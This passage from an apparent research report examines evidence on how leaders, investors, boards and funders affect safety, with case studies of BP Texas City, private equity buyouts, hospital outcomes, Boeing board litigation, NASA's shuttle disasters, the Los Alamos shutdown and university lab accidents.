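Many studies ask the same workers about both their leaders and the safety climate. Someone who is fed up with a supervisor may also give the company's safety policies low marks. That creates a correlation between leadership and climate even if the supervisor has no effect on safety.

In Wu and colleagues' data, workers who thought highly of their supervisor also tended to think highly of the company's safety climate, with a correlation of 0.45. But their opinion of the climate had almost no relationship (−0.03) with how closely they said they followed the rules. Some of the 0.45 correlation may reflect general goodwill toward the company.

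Tucker's figures give a rough idea of how much correlations between safety ratings can depend on whether the same people give both. When the same employees rated senior management and supervisors, the correlation was 0.72. It was 0.36 when senior managers rated the chief executive and employees rated supervisors. Some drop is to be expected because a chief executive is further from the front line than senior managers are, but part of it probably comes from asking different people.

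Surveying people only once is also a problem, because a recent accident, or the lack of one, can change how they rate their leaders. Injury records avoid some of these difficulties, but employers supply the figures. If a chief executive punishes managers for high injury counts, reported injuries may fall without any improvement in safety.

An experiment can test cause more directly. *Collaboration, Workplace Practice Adoption, and Performance* reports one involving 12,761 small and medium-sized firms, in which researchers encouraged owners and managers to work with their employees on safety. The firms did more safety training and had fewer and less severe accidents. This is good evidence that changing what managers do can prevent harm, but the experiment didn't test what happens when a board replaces the manager.

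### Why a low injury rate can hide a coming disaster

Even an accurate injury count can miss the worst dangers. Engineers distinguish personal safety, which covers falls, cuts and similar accidents, from process safety, which covers fires, explosions and toxic releases. Handrails and gloves prevent many everyday injuries but don't keep a corroded pipe from leaking.

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. Liquid poured out of a vent stack, and its vapor exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the refinery's very low rate of personal injuries had given BP a misleading picture of the danger. Most of the tower's start-ups in the previous five years had also involved abnormally high liquid levels and pressures, but none had ended in an explosion.

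BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine its five American refineries. In January 2007 the panel reported that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that it was controlling the risk of major accidents.

A long quiet period is weak evidence of safety when disasters are rare. Suppose one plant has a 1-in-50 chance of an explosion each year and another has a 1-in-500 chance. The first is ten times as dangerous, yet it has about an 82% chance of going ten years without an explosion, compared with 98% for the second. Ten years without an explosion therefore does little to show which plant is which. Few chief executives stay much longer than that, so many reckless ones will leave without having had a disaster.

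Chen and colleagues' injury rates are therefore weak evidence about whether overconfident leaders make explosions more likely. If the accidents in Banerjee and colleagues' study are largely chemical releases, their data come closer to measuring process safety, which is a reason not to dismiss their result despite its problems.

The Baker panel held BP's chief executive, John Browne, partly responsible. Browne was well known for his leadership on climate change, and the panel believed that comparable leadership on process safety would probably have made the refineries safer. The panel had interviewed staff and inspected the sites, but it did not measure this effect. It also found that each of the five refineries had its own process safety culture, although all five had the same chief executive.

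The panel's recommendations went beyond choosing better leaders. It wanted BP to track warning signs of a major accident separately from injuries. A virus laboratory could do the same by recording failed air filters and overdue repairs as well as needle injuries. The panel also recommended that BP's board hire an independent monitor to report to the directors on process safety for at least five years.

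## Do investor pressure and board oversight change safety?

Investors can make a workplace safer or more dangerous without replacing its leader. American workers were injured more often when their company only just met its profit forecast, and less often after private equity firms bought the listed company they worked for. Patients mostly fared worse when private equity bought their hospital. A plausible explanation is that owners take more care to prevent harm when they, rather than somebody else, would have to pay for it. Hospitals with attentive boards tend to have better results, but it's unclear whether the boards are the reason.

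### Injuries when a company just meets its forecast

Investors can react badly when a company's profits fall even slightly short of stock analysts' forecasts. eBay's share price fell 22% when its earnings for the last quarter of 2004 came in one cent below the forecast, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). A manager who expects to miss the forecast by a cent can still postpone some training or ask for more overtime.

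Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, used OSHA injury records to study the effect of such decisions. No database lists the managers who felt under pressure, so they selected companies that had met or narrowly beaten their earnings forecast. Earlier research had shown that these companies more often adjust their spending or accounts to reach the target. According to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), the study covered 868 companies from 2002 to 2011, and injury rates were 5% to 15% higher at those that had met or narrowly beaten their forecast.

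Injury rates were highest at companies that just met or narrowly beat their forecast. The comparison group included both companies that missed their forecast and companies that beat it comfortably, so this pattern is hard to explain without pressure to reach the target. We would expect the highest rates at the companies that missed if bad management alone caused the injuries, and at the companies that did best if the cause was factories working flat out in a good year.

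Among companies that just met or beat analysts' earnings forecasts, injuries were higher where employees produced more and where managers had cut optional spending, which includes training and supervision. The link between just meeting forecasts and injuries was weaker in highly unionized industries. It was also weaker where injuries raised a company's insurance premiums more, and at companies with many government contracts, which they can lose over a bad safety record.

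The study can't show where the pressure came from. A chief executive may try to meet the forecast because shareholders demand it or because of a bonus. Some executives might also put the share price ahead of safety no matter who the investors were, in which case the study partly measured the executives' own priorities rather than the investors' influence.

### Worker injuries after private equity buyouts

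In a buyout, a private equity firm uses investors' money and borrowed money to buy a whole company, which it usually hopes to sell at a profit within several years. One might expect an owner with large debts and a deadline to skimp on maintenance, and cost-cutting can have that effect. Investigators of the Texas City explosion found that BP's managers had cut a replacement pressure valve from the draft budget in each of the two preceding years.

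Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found that injuries fell at workplaces of listed American companies after private equity firms bought them. They matched each workplace bought between 1997 and 2007 with up to five others of similar size in the same industry that private equity never bought. Between the four years before the purchase and the four years after it, the injury rate fell by 11.1% to 15.0% relative to the matched workplaces. That is about four fewer injuries a year at a workplace of average size (448 employees). The improvement appeared in the second year and lasted at least until the fourth.

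New owners might have discouraged staff from reporting injuries, so Cohn and colleagues also checked the results of surprise inspections. Inspectors became 22% to 29% less likely to find a serious violation at the acquired workplaces, compared with similar ones. This is good evidence that the workplaces really became safer.

New leaders don't seem to explain the improvement. Injuries fell less at companies that got a new chief executive, and replacing the chair or adding directors made no measurable difference. Perhaps the new owners replaced chief executives mainly at troubled companies, where safety was harder to improve. Still, the result weakens the case that owners affect safety mostly through their choice of leader.

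Executives told the researchers about closer monitoring at every level, often with more detailed reports on daily operations. At Garden Ridge Pottery, a partner in the private equity firm worked various shop-floor jobs to learn how the company ran. Several executives said the new owners would accept lower profits for a while. A former private equity executive said some plans included two years of falling earnings, and added, "you don't have that luxury in a public environment". The executives were describing their own work, and not everyone the researchers approached agreed to speak.

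There is some evidence that buyouts relieved short-term pressure. Injuries fell more at companies whose accounts suggested they had been inflating their earnings, and at those whose shareholders had traded most often. They fell less where the buyout left the company with more debt. Cohn and colleagues found no change in injuries after buyouts of companies that were already private, but they had too few of these cases to rule one out.

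### Patients at hospitals bought by private equity

*Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) compared 51 American hospitals that private equity firms had acquired with 259 similar hospitals that they had not. It counted preventable harms, such as falls and infections, in the three years before and after each purchase. The patients all had Medicare, the public insurance program that mainly covers older people.

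These harms rose by 25.4% at the acquired hospitals relative to the others, or about one more harm for every 2,200 stays. Falls rose by 27%. Infections from central lines, which are tubes placed in large veins, rose by 38% even though the hospitals inserted 16% fewer lines. Infections after certain operations doubled, but there were too few operations to be confident about the comparison.

Deaths in the acquired hospitals fell slightly, but by 30 days after discharge these hospitals had no advantage. They had also begun admitting slightly younger patients and transferring more people elsewhere, so some of the deaths probably happened in other places.

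A later study by some of the same researchers compared emergency departments at 49 acquired hospitals with those at 293 others, according to Miller's *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity*. Deaths rose by seven per 10,000 visits from a base of 52, or about 13%. The acquired hospitals had cut emergency department salaries by 18% and full-time staff by nearly 12%, relative to the others, and the researchers think these cuts are the likely cause. They found no significant difference in deaths in intensive care, although salaries fell there too, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds*.

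Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* that private equity ownership of nursing homes raised residents' mortality by 11%. Homes owned by private equity took in healthier people, so the increase appeared only after the researchers corrected for this. Nurse staffing also declined.

Other studies found better outcomes or little change after private equity acquisitions. *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions* (Cerullo, Yang and colleagues, 2022) found that heart attack patients at acquired hospitals were 1.4 percentage points less likely to die within 30 days, but found no significant differences for four other conditions. *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* (Dixit, Philips and colleagues, 2026) found that patients' hospital admissions hardly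 changed after private equity bought their primary care practices.

It seems more likely than not that private equity owners made inpatient and emergency care somewhat more dangerous at the hospitals they bought. These hospitals had been following the same trend as the comparison hospitals, but harms rose after the purchase, and the staffing cuts are an obvious explanation. However, private equity firms don't choose hospitals at random, and Kannan and colleagues warn that their results do not prove cause.

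### Who pays for the harm?

The same kind of owner can protect factory workers and endanger patients if the owner would have to pay for more of the harm to the workers. Suppose a safety measure costs 60 and would prevent harm worth 100. Buying it saves 40 for an owner who would have to pay for all the harm, but loses 10 for one who would pay for only half. Managers under no pressure may decide out of habit or decency, but an owner determined to maximize profit will compare the costs. Tighter control by such an owner should therefore make a company safer when the owner would pay for all the harm and more dangerous when the owner would pay for only half.

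In *Does Private Equity Ownership Make Firms Cleaner?*, Bellon (2022) studied 166,279 American oil and gas wells. Operators fracture the rock by pumping in water mixed with chemicals, some of them toxic, and the risk of a pollution penalty varies by location. In states with stricter than average enforcement, private equity ownership was associated with about 25% less use of toxic chemicals, in relative terms. Because Bellon compared wells that the same company drilled in the same year, a general change in its technology or management can't explain the difference.

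A change in the law allowed a better test. In 2015, a federal agency issued rules for hydraulic fracturing on federal land and Native American reservations. A judge blocked the rules in 2016 and the Trump administration withdrew them in 2017, so for a while companies had little reason to expect regulation there. Companies owned by private equity increased their use of toxic chemicals on that land by about 40%, compared with companies of the same kind drilling elsewhere.

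Bellon also looked at contracts in which a private equity firm pays for wells in return for a share of the income but has no control over the company's managers. Under these contracts, companies did not use fewer toxic chemicals in the stricter states. This suggests the owners' influence came from control and not from money alone, at least for funders of this type.

A funder's liability can also affect how safely a company behaves, even if the funder has no control over the company. In 1996, Congress reduced the risk that a bank would have to pay to clean up land that a borrower had offered as security. Bellon (2026) found in *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* that borrowers whose banks benefited then polluted more and cut their investment in pollution control by 14.7%. Lenders that still faced the risk had offered worse terms, which gave their borrowers a financial reason to be careful. The law's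 effect on safety did not depend on anyone appointing a different chief executive.

Bellon (2022) suggests that the same logic reconciles the findings on workers and patients, since an injured worker has a clear claim against the employer, while patients harmed in health care often find it harder to hold anyone responsible. The explanation fits only partly, because hospitals do pay for some of the harm they cause. Patients can sue, and Medicare pays less to hospitals that perform badly on the conditions that Kannan and colleagues counted.

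The owners also cut different jobs. Cohn and colleagues found that employment fell by about 13% after buyouts, with the largest drops at the workplaces with the fewest injuries, probably because the owners were cutting office staff. Garden Ridge Pottery went from 350 administrators to 60. A hospital that wants to save as much on wages will probably have to cut nurses, who notice when a confused patient tries to get out of bed. The two explanations are compatible, since an owner who had to pay the full cost of every fall would be less inclined to cut nurses.

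Funders of research institutions would therefore have more reason to prevent some accidents than others. A virus laboratory may have to compensate a technician who is stuck by a needle. If a virus escapes and spreads, most victims could never prove where it came from. The damage could also far exceed everything the laboratory owns, and limited liability would protect its investors from having to pay the rest. The studies of factories and oil wells concern harms that a company can afford to pay for, so they may make owners look more careful than they would be about a catastrophe.

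### Who is watching?

Owners who would pay for an accident still need to notice when the risk of one is rising. Analysts could help by visiting sites and asking questions, but their forecasts also put managers under pressure, which could make safety worse. Bradley, Mao and Zhang (2018) tested both possibilities in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* Among 1,856 companies, those followed by many analysts had about 16% fewer injuries than those followed by few, even after accounting for attempts to meet earnings forecasts.

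Safer companies might attract more analysts, so Bradley and colleagues studied companies that lost an analyst for reasons unrelated to safety, when brokerages closed or merged. Injury rates at these companies ended up 33% higher than at comparable ones. An effect that large is hard to believe, because a company normally loses only an analyst or two this way, but the direction may be right. Companies with more analysts were also more likely to tie the chief executive's pay to safety, and they discussed safety more on calls with investors.

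Shareholders' attention also seems to matter. Researchers usually treat big investors as distracted when something dramatic happens at unrelated companies they own. Zhang (2025), in *Essays on Corporate Social Responsibility*, found more injuries at companies with distracted shareholders, especially badly governed companies. When shareholders were distracted, companies also spent less on safety, gave workers more to do and manipulated their earnings more. If shareholders only pushed for profit, their distraction should have eased the pressure on workers.

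In another essay, Zhang found fewer injuries at companies whose top managers included the general counsel, the company's chief lawyer. That fits the idea that liability makes companies careful if someone senior is thinking about it.

Public attention may also improve safety. *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* (Liang, Qi and colleagues, 2022) found that listed companies have fewer injuries than comparable private ones. Newspapers cover listed companies' accidents more, and regulators inspect these companies more often and fine them more heavily. When local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed companies than at private ones.

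This seems to contradict Cohn and colleagues, who found that injuries fell when companies left the stock market. They also found larger falls at companies that many analysts had followed, although Bradley and colleagues' results suggest that those companies would lose the most protection by leaving. Private equity may more than make up for the lost publicity by replacing thousands of inattentive shareholders with one owner that reads the injury figures. An ordinary private company has neither the publicity nor that kind of owner. But these studies were not designed to fit together, and most of them use the same ten years of OSHA records, so the disagreement may also come from how they chose companies to compare.

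### What boards do at better hospitals

A public inquiry reported in 2013 that the board of Stafford Hospital in England had failed to listen to patients and staff and had tolerated poor standards of care. *Roles and behaviours of diligent and dynamic healthcare boards* (Chambers, Smith and colleagues, 2019) says the board was largely unaware of daily life on the wards and concentrated on financial strategy.

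*Board oversight of quality* (Jiang, Lockee and colleagues, 2009) used survey data to compare board practices with quality of care and mortality at 490 American hospitals. Hospitals did better on both measures if the board had a quality committee, set goals for quality, helped choose the hospital's priorities for improving it, and discussed it at meetings. They also did better if the board tracked results against national benchmarks and if senior executives' evaluations depended on quality and safety. The link to evaluations is similar to Tucker's finding that safety can hold up under a poor chief executive when managers' performance reviews take it into account.

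A survey of 722 board chairs by Jha and Epstein (2010) gave similar results. *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety* (Parand, Dopson and colleagues, 2014) reports that boards of high-performing hospitals were more likely to discuss quality at every meeting and to spend at least a fifth of their time on it. Many boards did neither, and only 42% of the hospitals had boards that spent that much time on quality. In an earlier survey, only about 55% of chief executives said that quality counted in their own evaluation.

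Board discussion of safety can go with better care without causing it, so the link alone does not show that boards should discuss safety more. A hospital that is running well has time to discuss quality, while the board of a hospital about to run out of money will discuss money. A rich hospital can afford both more nurses and a better-organized board. A good chief executive may be responsible for both the low mortality and the tidy charts that the directors look at. The bias can also run in the opposite direction, because a hospital that has just had a scandal may set up a committee, which would make committees look worse than they are.

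The information about the boards also comes from people with an interest in the answer. In a Canadian survey that Parand and colleagues describe, 55% of board chairs rated their own board as very or extremely effective at overseeing quality and safety. Parand and colleagues screened more than 15,000 titles but included only 19 studies, few of which measured results objectively.

In *How do hospital boards govern for quality improvement?*, Jones, Pomeroy and colleagues (2017) studied 15 health care organizations in England over 30 months. They observed 60 hours of board meetings and carried out 65 interviews instead of relying only on questionnaires. They then rated how well each board governed efforts to improve care, and five boards got the top rating.

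The better boards left the details of quality to a committee they trusted and took up only the problems it passed on to them, so they did not necessarily talk about quality the most. At one badly rated organization, the committee's last three meetings had lacked a quorum, and the whole board was trying to do the committee's work. Counting the minutes spent on quality, as the American surveys did, could therefore make this board look better because its committee had failed. The better boards also made their own plans beyond what regulators required, and they had doctors or nurses among their active leaders.

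Jones and colleagues rated the boards' conduct, not patient outcomes, so the study can't show whether the top five ran safer hospitals. Six of the boards had taken part in a development program, and six others were chosen to match them. Two boards in each group received the top rating. This comparison is a poor test of the program because the ratings drew on observations from the whole period, but it gives no sign that the training greatly changed the boards. To find out whether boards make hospitals safer, researchers would have to assign such a program at random among many hospitals and compare infection rates.

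### The legal duty to monitor safety

Delaware courts rarely second-guess a board's decisions, but they can hold directors responsible for paying no attention. Under the doctrine from the 1996 *Caremark* case, directors must try in good faith to set up a system that reports serious risks to the board, and must not knowingly ignore its warnings. The judge in that case said this might be the hardest kind of claim in corporate law for a shareholder to win, and for more than twenty years few shareholders won one.

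*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made it easier for shareholders to sue directors for failing to oversee safety. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company recalled all its products and laid off over a third of its workers. A shareholder obtained board records and argued that the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety, and no requirement that managers report on it. Managers had received alarming test results that never reached the board.

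The company replied that it followed food safety regulations and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. Delaware's Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because food safety is "mission critical" for a company that makes only ice cream, and the directors themselves had to make an effort to monitor it. The court let the lawsuit go ahead.

*In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) applied the same reasoning to a much larger company. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software relied on a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed shareholders to sue the directors. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for airplane safety, the board did not discuss it regularly, and managers had no duty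 to report on it. After the first crash, the directors allegedly treated the crash mainly as a publicity and legal problem.

Both rulings came before trial, when a judge must assume the shareholders' allegations are true. Boeing's directors settled, so no court decided whether they had failed in their duty.

Boeing is also a poor example of a board replacing a cautious leader with a risk-taker. The directors supported the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, for months after the second crash and dismissed him in December 2019, while the plane was still grounded. His replacement, David Calhoun, had been on the board for ten years, including the whole period in which it allegedly failed to monitor safety.

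The duty to monitor leaves boards considerable freedom. Directors who receive a safety report every month, discuss it, and approve a dangerous but legal plan have probably done what the law requires. Directors breach the duty through ignorance or bad faith, so a well-informed board that sincerely makes a bad decision can still comply with it.

Directors also have little of their own money at stake in these lawsuits. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, and their insurers paid. Shareholders sue on behalf of the company, so any damages go to the company, and the people who were hurt have to sue separately. Fear of embarrassment may still influence directors, since few want a judge to describe in public what they never asked about.

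As part of the settlement, Boeing agreed to have directors with safety expertise and an ombudsperson employees could bring concerns to. It had already set up a board committee on aerospace safety in 2019, similar to the committee OpenAI's nonprofit has for the safety of its models. In January 2024, more than four years after Boeing set up the committee, a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight, though nobody died. Investigators found that the plane had left the factory without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place.

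## How did funding and leadership shape safety at NASA, Los Alamos and university laboratories?

Official investigators found that decisions by the White House and Congress helped weaken safety at NASA. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, the government wanted tighter control, and a director who stopped nearly all work lost the support of many of his staff. The problem in two accidents at university chemistry laboratories was closer to neglect. None of these is a clear case of a funder replacing a cautious leader with a risk-taker, though NASA did lose at least one cautious manager.

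### How NASA got used to damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, past the rubber O-rings that should have sealed it. Engineers had known for years that gas sometimes eroded these rings.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in a 1996 book about the Challenger launch, called this process "normalization of deviance". The joint's design allowed no erosion of the O-rings. When engineers first found some, they analyzed the damage and concluded that the joint could tolerate it. A little erosion then counted as normal, so the next damaged ring seemed to confirm the analysis. When worse damage appeared, they raised the limit again. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), from the official inquiry into the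 next shuttle disaster, compares this growing range of accepted damage to "an elastic waistband".

In January 1985, a shuttle launched after three unusually cold nights on the pad, and gas got past the first O-ring and reached the second. Engineers realized they needed to know how cold affected the O-rings, but a year later they still had no good data, partly because they thought such weather was unlikely to return.

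The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended a delay and a minimum launch temperature of 53°F. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers left the conference call to discuss it, and a senior vice president told them to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". The managers then withdrew the recommendation. Nobody had thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the call. Engineers normally had to prove that a launch was safe, but that night they had to prove that it was unsafe, which they couldn't do because they lacked the necessary tests.

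The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated Challenger, compared such launches to Russian roulette. The Columbia investigators thought the comparison was true only in hindsight, because someone playing Russian roulette knows the danger. Most NASA managers believed that each launch was safe. Those who launched over Thiokol's objections acted like risk-takers, but an interviewer who met them a month earlier would probably have seen careful people who followed the procedures. A board may therefore struggle to screen out such managers.

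The commission found that pressure to fly more often had shortened training and left NASA short of spare parts. It found no outside pressure to launch that day, though some people suspected that the White House had wanted the shuttle in orbit for the president's State of the Union address that evening. Kroll and colleagues treat Challenger as a classic failure to combine what separate teams knew about a risk.

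### Budget cuts and the people who objected

The president appoints NASA's administrator with the Senate's consent, and Congress funds the agency, which has no board of directors. After the Cold War, neither the White House nor Congress wanted to spend more on space, and NASA's leaders tried to make the agency more efficient instead of giving up any major program. In the decade before 2003, NASA's budget lost 13% of its purchasing power, while the shuttle program's lost about 40%.

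In 1994, the White House budget office required NASA to cover any cost overruns on the International Space Station from its human spaceflight budget, where the shuttle was the only other large program. In the 1997 budget year, NASA moved $190 million from the shuttle to the station. The shuttle workforce, including contractors, fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002.

In 1992 the White House had also replaced NASA's leader, Richard Truly, with Daniel Goldin, an aerospace executive. Truly had managed the shuttle's return to flight after Challenger and had said that NASA would always have to treat the shuttle as a test vehicle. Goldin said in 1994 that warnings about budget cuts harming shuttle safety were "a bunch of crap".

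The record only partly supports the view that a cautious leader, Truly, gave way to a risk-taker, Goldin. NASA announced its first plan to cut the shuttle's costs in 1991, under Truly. In 1999 Goldin told the White House that the country faced a "Space Launch Crisis" and that the money for safety upgrades was inadequate. The Columbia investigators do not suggest that the White House replaced Truly for being too careful.

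Bryan O'Connor ran the shuttle program from NASA's headquarters, where the agency had moved it after Challenger to improve communication. NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, wanted to move it back to the Johnson Space Center in Houston. O'Connor objected that this would restore a flawed structure, and told a newspaper, "It is a safety issue". Goldin heard him out several times but went ahead, and O'Connor resigned in 1996. The director of the Kennedy Space Center, Roy Bridges, later threatened to resign over cuts to his staff, especially those who worked on safety. By 2000, NASA had accepted that the cuts had gone too far and was hiring again.

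Advisers had given Goldin reasons to think the cuts were safe. A 1995 advisory committee called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended a smaller safety organization "without reducing safety". NASA's outside safety panel replied that this "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". NASA followed the committee and gave much of the shuttle's daily operation to one contractor. But in 1996 the safety panel concluded that the streamlining had not created unacceptable risks.

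### A deadline from the budget office

By 2001, the space station was $4 billion over budget. Sean O'Keefe, the deputy director of the White House budget office, told Congress that NASA needed new leadership and would have to prove it could control costs before the government would consider a larger station. A week later, the president nominated O'Keefe to lead the agency.

NASA's plan required it to launch a station module called Node 2 on February 19, 2004. The date was realistic when managers first approved it, but delays soon used up the slack. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the launch. By late 2002, the schedule called for 10 flights in less than 16 months, and managers were planning work over the holidays and hiring a third shift. Senior officials told investigators there was no undue pressure, but employees said there was, and the investigators believed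 the employees.

NASA had meanwhile come to accept another fault. Insulating foam was not supposed to break off the shuttle's fuel tank, but it often did, and engineers came to see the damage as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, a large piece broke off and damaged a booster. NASA had formally classed every earlier known loss from that part of the tank as an anomaly, but managers gave this one a lower status and let the deadline for explaining it slip until after the next two flights.

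Columbia made the second of those flights, and foam struck its left wing about 82 seconds after liftoff on January 16, 2003. Engineers asked for Defense Department images of the wing, but managers refused. Linda Ham, who led the team managing the mission, admitted in an email that NASA's reasoning for flying after the October foam loss had been "lousy". She was also responsible for preparing the next launch, which a serious finding about foam could have delayed. Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth on February 1, killing its seven astronauts.

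Safety staff attended the meetings about the foam but said little. After Challenger, the presidential commission had recommended an independent safety office with direct authority across NASA. NASA created the office without that authority, and the shuttle program kept paying for much of its own safety oversight. In 1990, Congress's auditors at the GAO warned that NASA's safety offices depended on money from the activities they oversaw. By 2003, one official in Houston both advised the shuttle's manager on safety and organized the supposedly independent safety review before each launch.

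### How far the evidence reaches

The Columbia investigators used official figures, emails and briefing charts to document the budgets, the staff cuts and the deadline thoroughly. They partly inferred the connection between the deadline and the foam decision, writing that the schedule "appears to have influenced" managers and was "surely" in the back of the managers' minds.

The inference is reasonable, because stopping to fix the foam could have made NASA miss the Node 2 date and kept a station crew in orbit beyond the agreed limit of 180 days. But engineers had been getting used to foam damage since the 1980s, long before anyone set the deadline. The deadline probably made that habit harder to break.

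The investigators found "no straightforward answer" to whether the budget had threatened safety. The officials who set the budget thought it was enough, and NASA's headquarters agreed until 1999. But the investigators concluded that the program had been running with too little margin, and they told the White House and Congress to accept their share of responsibility.

They put less weight on individual leaders. NASA had changed administrators several times between the two disasters, yet the habits that led to Challenger had returned. O'Keefe was also not simply reckless. In 2002 he moved the shuttle program back to headquarters, as O'Connor had wanted, and O'Connor returned that year as NASA's head of safety.

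### What NASA changed

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority could waive technical requirements, and it would check that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund the authority, and would fund and direct the shuttle's safety staff.

One model was the Navy's nuclear reactor program, where the people responsible for technical standards do not answer to managers worried about deadlines. Its director serves for at least eight years, which also protects the program from sudden changes in leadership. Another was the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks Air Force rockets before launch. The investigators reported failure rates of 2.9% for launches with these checks and 14.6% for commercial launches, although other differences between the rockets may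 explain part of the gap.

NASA created a technical authority and a separate engineering and safety center. When the shuttle flew again in July 2005, it shed more foam, and NASA grounded it for another year. Before the next flight, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety, O'Connor, both formally recorded that they opposed launching. The administrator, Michael Griffin, launched anyway, arguing that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. O'Connor and the chief engineer accepted that argument and did not appeal, and the crew returned safely.

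Although the reforms had not given O'Connor a veto, they had made it more likely that whoever decided to take a risk would hear objections first. That had not happened before the Challenger and Columbia accidents. The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without another fatal accident, but this is weak evidence that it had become safer. At its earlier rate of 2 fatal accidents in 113 flights, it would have had about a 68% chance of doing the same.

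### The shutdown at Los Alamos

Pete Nanos, a retired vice admiral, became director of Los Alamos in 2003. The University of California had managed the laboratory for the government for six decades, but after a series of scandals, the Energy Department had just decided to let others compete for the contract. That December, staff could not account for ten classified disks. The federal agency that oversees the laboratory said it was "disturbed" that employees had not learned to look after such material, but it approved of Nanos's response, according to the Los Angeles Times' *10 Missing Disks Prompt Los Alamos to Halt Some Work*.

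In July 2004, an inventory suggested that two more disks were missing. A week later, a laser injured a 20-year-old intern's retina, the Daily Bruin (2004) reported. On July 16, Nanos stopped almost all work, including research on genes and climate. Only critical work, mostly on nuclear weapons, continued. He had concluded that people throughout the laboratory were failing to follow procedures, according to Rankin's *Los Alamos science on hold*.

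Nanos told staff in an email, "I don't care how many people I have to fire" (quoted by Boing Boing, 2004). By August he had put 23 employees on leave, according to the Daily Bruin. The Los Angeles Times' *Safety and Security Breaches at Los Alamos Nuclear Lab* reported that five people had lost their jobs by mid-September, although a senator had already said that the missing disks might be a mistake.

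In January 2005, the Energy Department concluded that someone had mistakenly recorded bar codes for two Los Alamos disks that were never made, and an FBI investigation supported that conclusion, according to the Associated Press' *Critical Los Alamos Security Report Released* (2005). The government still cut the university's fee by $5.8 million because the error had exposed serious weaknesses in how the laboratory tracked secrets, SpaceWar reported.

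Many scientists were furious. Holian (2004), in *Is There Really a Cowboy Culture of Arrogance at Los Alamos?*, complained that Nanos had closed the whole laboratory when investigators had barely started work. Physics Today's *LANL Resumes Work, Morale Stays Low* reported that colleagues raised money for the legal costs of scientists facing discipline. Employees also attacked Nanos on a public blog, many anonymously. Some work took months to restart. According to the GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), nearly all of the laboratory's most important programs suffered but later recovered, and the full cost remained uncertain.

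Nanos left in May 2005 for a job at a Defense Department agency. That December, the Energy Department awarded the contract to a company formed by the University of California, the engineering firm Bechtel and two other businesses. The university kept a share of the management but lost sole control. The government had announced the competition more than a year before the shutdown, so the shutdown did not cause it, though it may have hurt the university's bid.

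### Was Nanos a cautious leader?

Nanos acted cautiously on this occasion, stopping work because of possible harm. But it is hard to argue that funders removed him for it, because they had been pressing for stricter control. Nanos told staff that "some very powerful people in Congress" doubted whether an academic culture could run a secure laboratory. The visible opposition came from his staff. Some critics suspected that he was trying to save the university's contract. This is plausible, since Su (2004), in *Security breaches threaten lab control*, described the contract as in jeopardy, but it remains a guess about his motives.

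The way the Los Alamos director stopped work may also have made the laboratory less safe. Aircraft carrier crews can raise an alarm without fear of punishment, but he responded to a report of missing disks by threatening mass dismissals before anyone knew whether the disks existed. An employee who found another gap in the inventory would have had good reason not to report it.

It is unclear whether employees actually reported less. The laboratory accused the scientist it fired over the laser injury of taking part in a cover-up, so some people may already have been hiding problems.

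The crackdown did not solve the laboratory's problems. In October 2006, police on a drug raid found classified documents in the home of a woman who had worked for one of its contractors. The GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) describes a decade of trouble with security and worker safety. By then the laboratory had a new director and a new managing company.

### Two university accidents

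On December 29, 2008, Sheri Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was using a syringe to transfer a liquid that catches fire in air. The plunger came out, and the liquid set her clothes alight. She was not wearing a lab coat, and she died of her burns 18 days later.

About two months before the fire, university inspectors found that people in the laboratory were not wearing lab coats, and the laboratory had not fixed this by the time of the fire. California's workplace safety regulator fined the university $31,875, a trivial sum for an institution of that size. In 2011, prosecutors charged the professor in charge, Patrick Harran, and the university's governing board with felonies. They dropped the case against the board in 2012 after it accepted responsibility for conditions in the laboratory and agreed to improve safety. Harran avoided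 a trial by reaching a settlement in 2014.

On January 7, 2010, Preston Brown, a graduate student at Texas Tech University, was grinding an explosive compound when it detonated. He lost three fingers and injured an eye. His professors had told students to make no more than 100 milligrams at a time, but he and another student had made about 10 grams, a hundred times the limit. The professors had given the limit only verbally and had no system for checking that students followed it.

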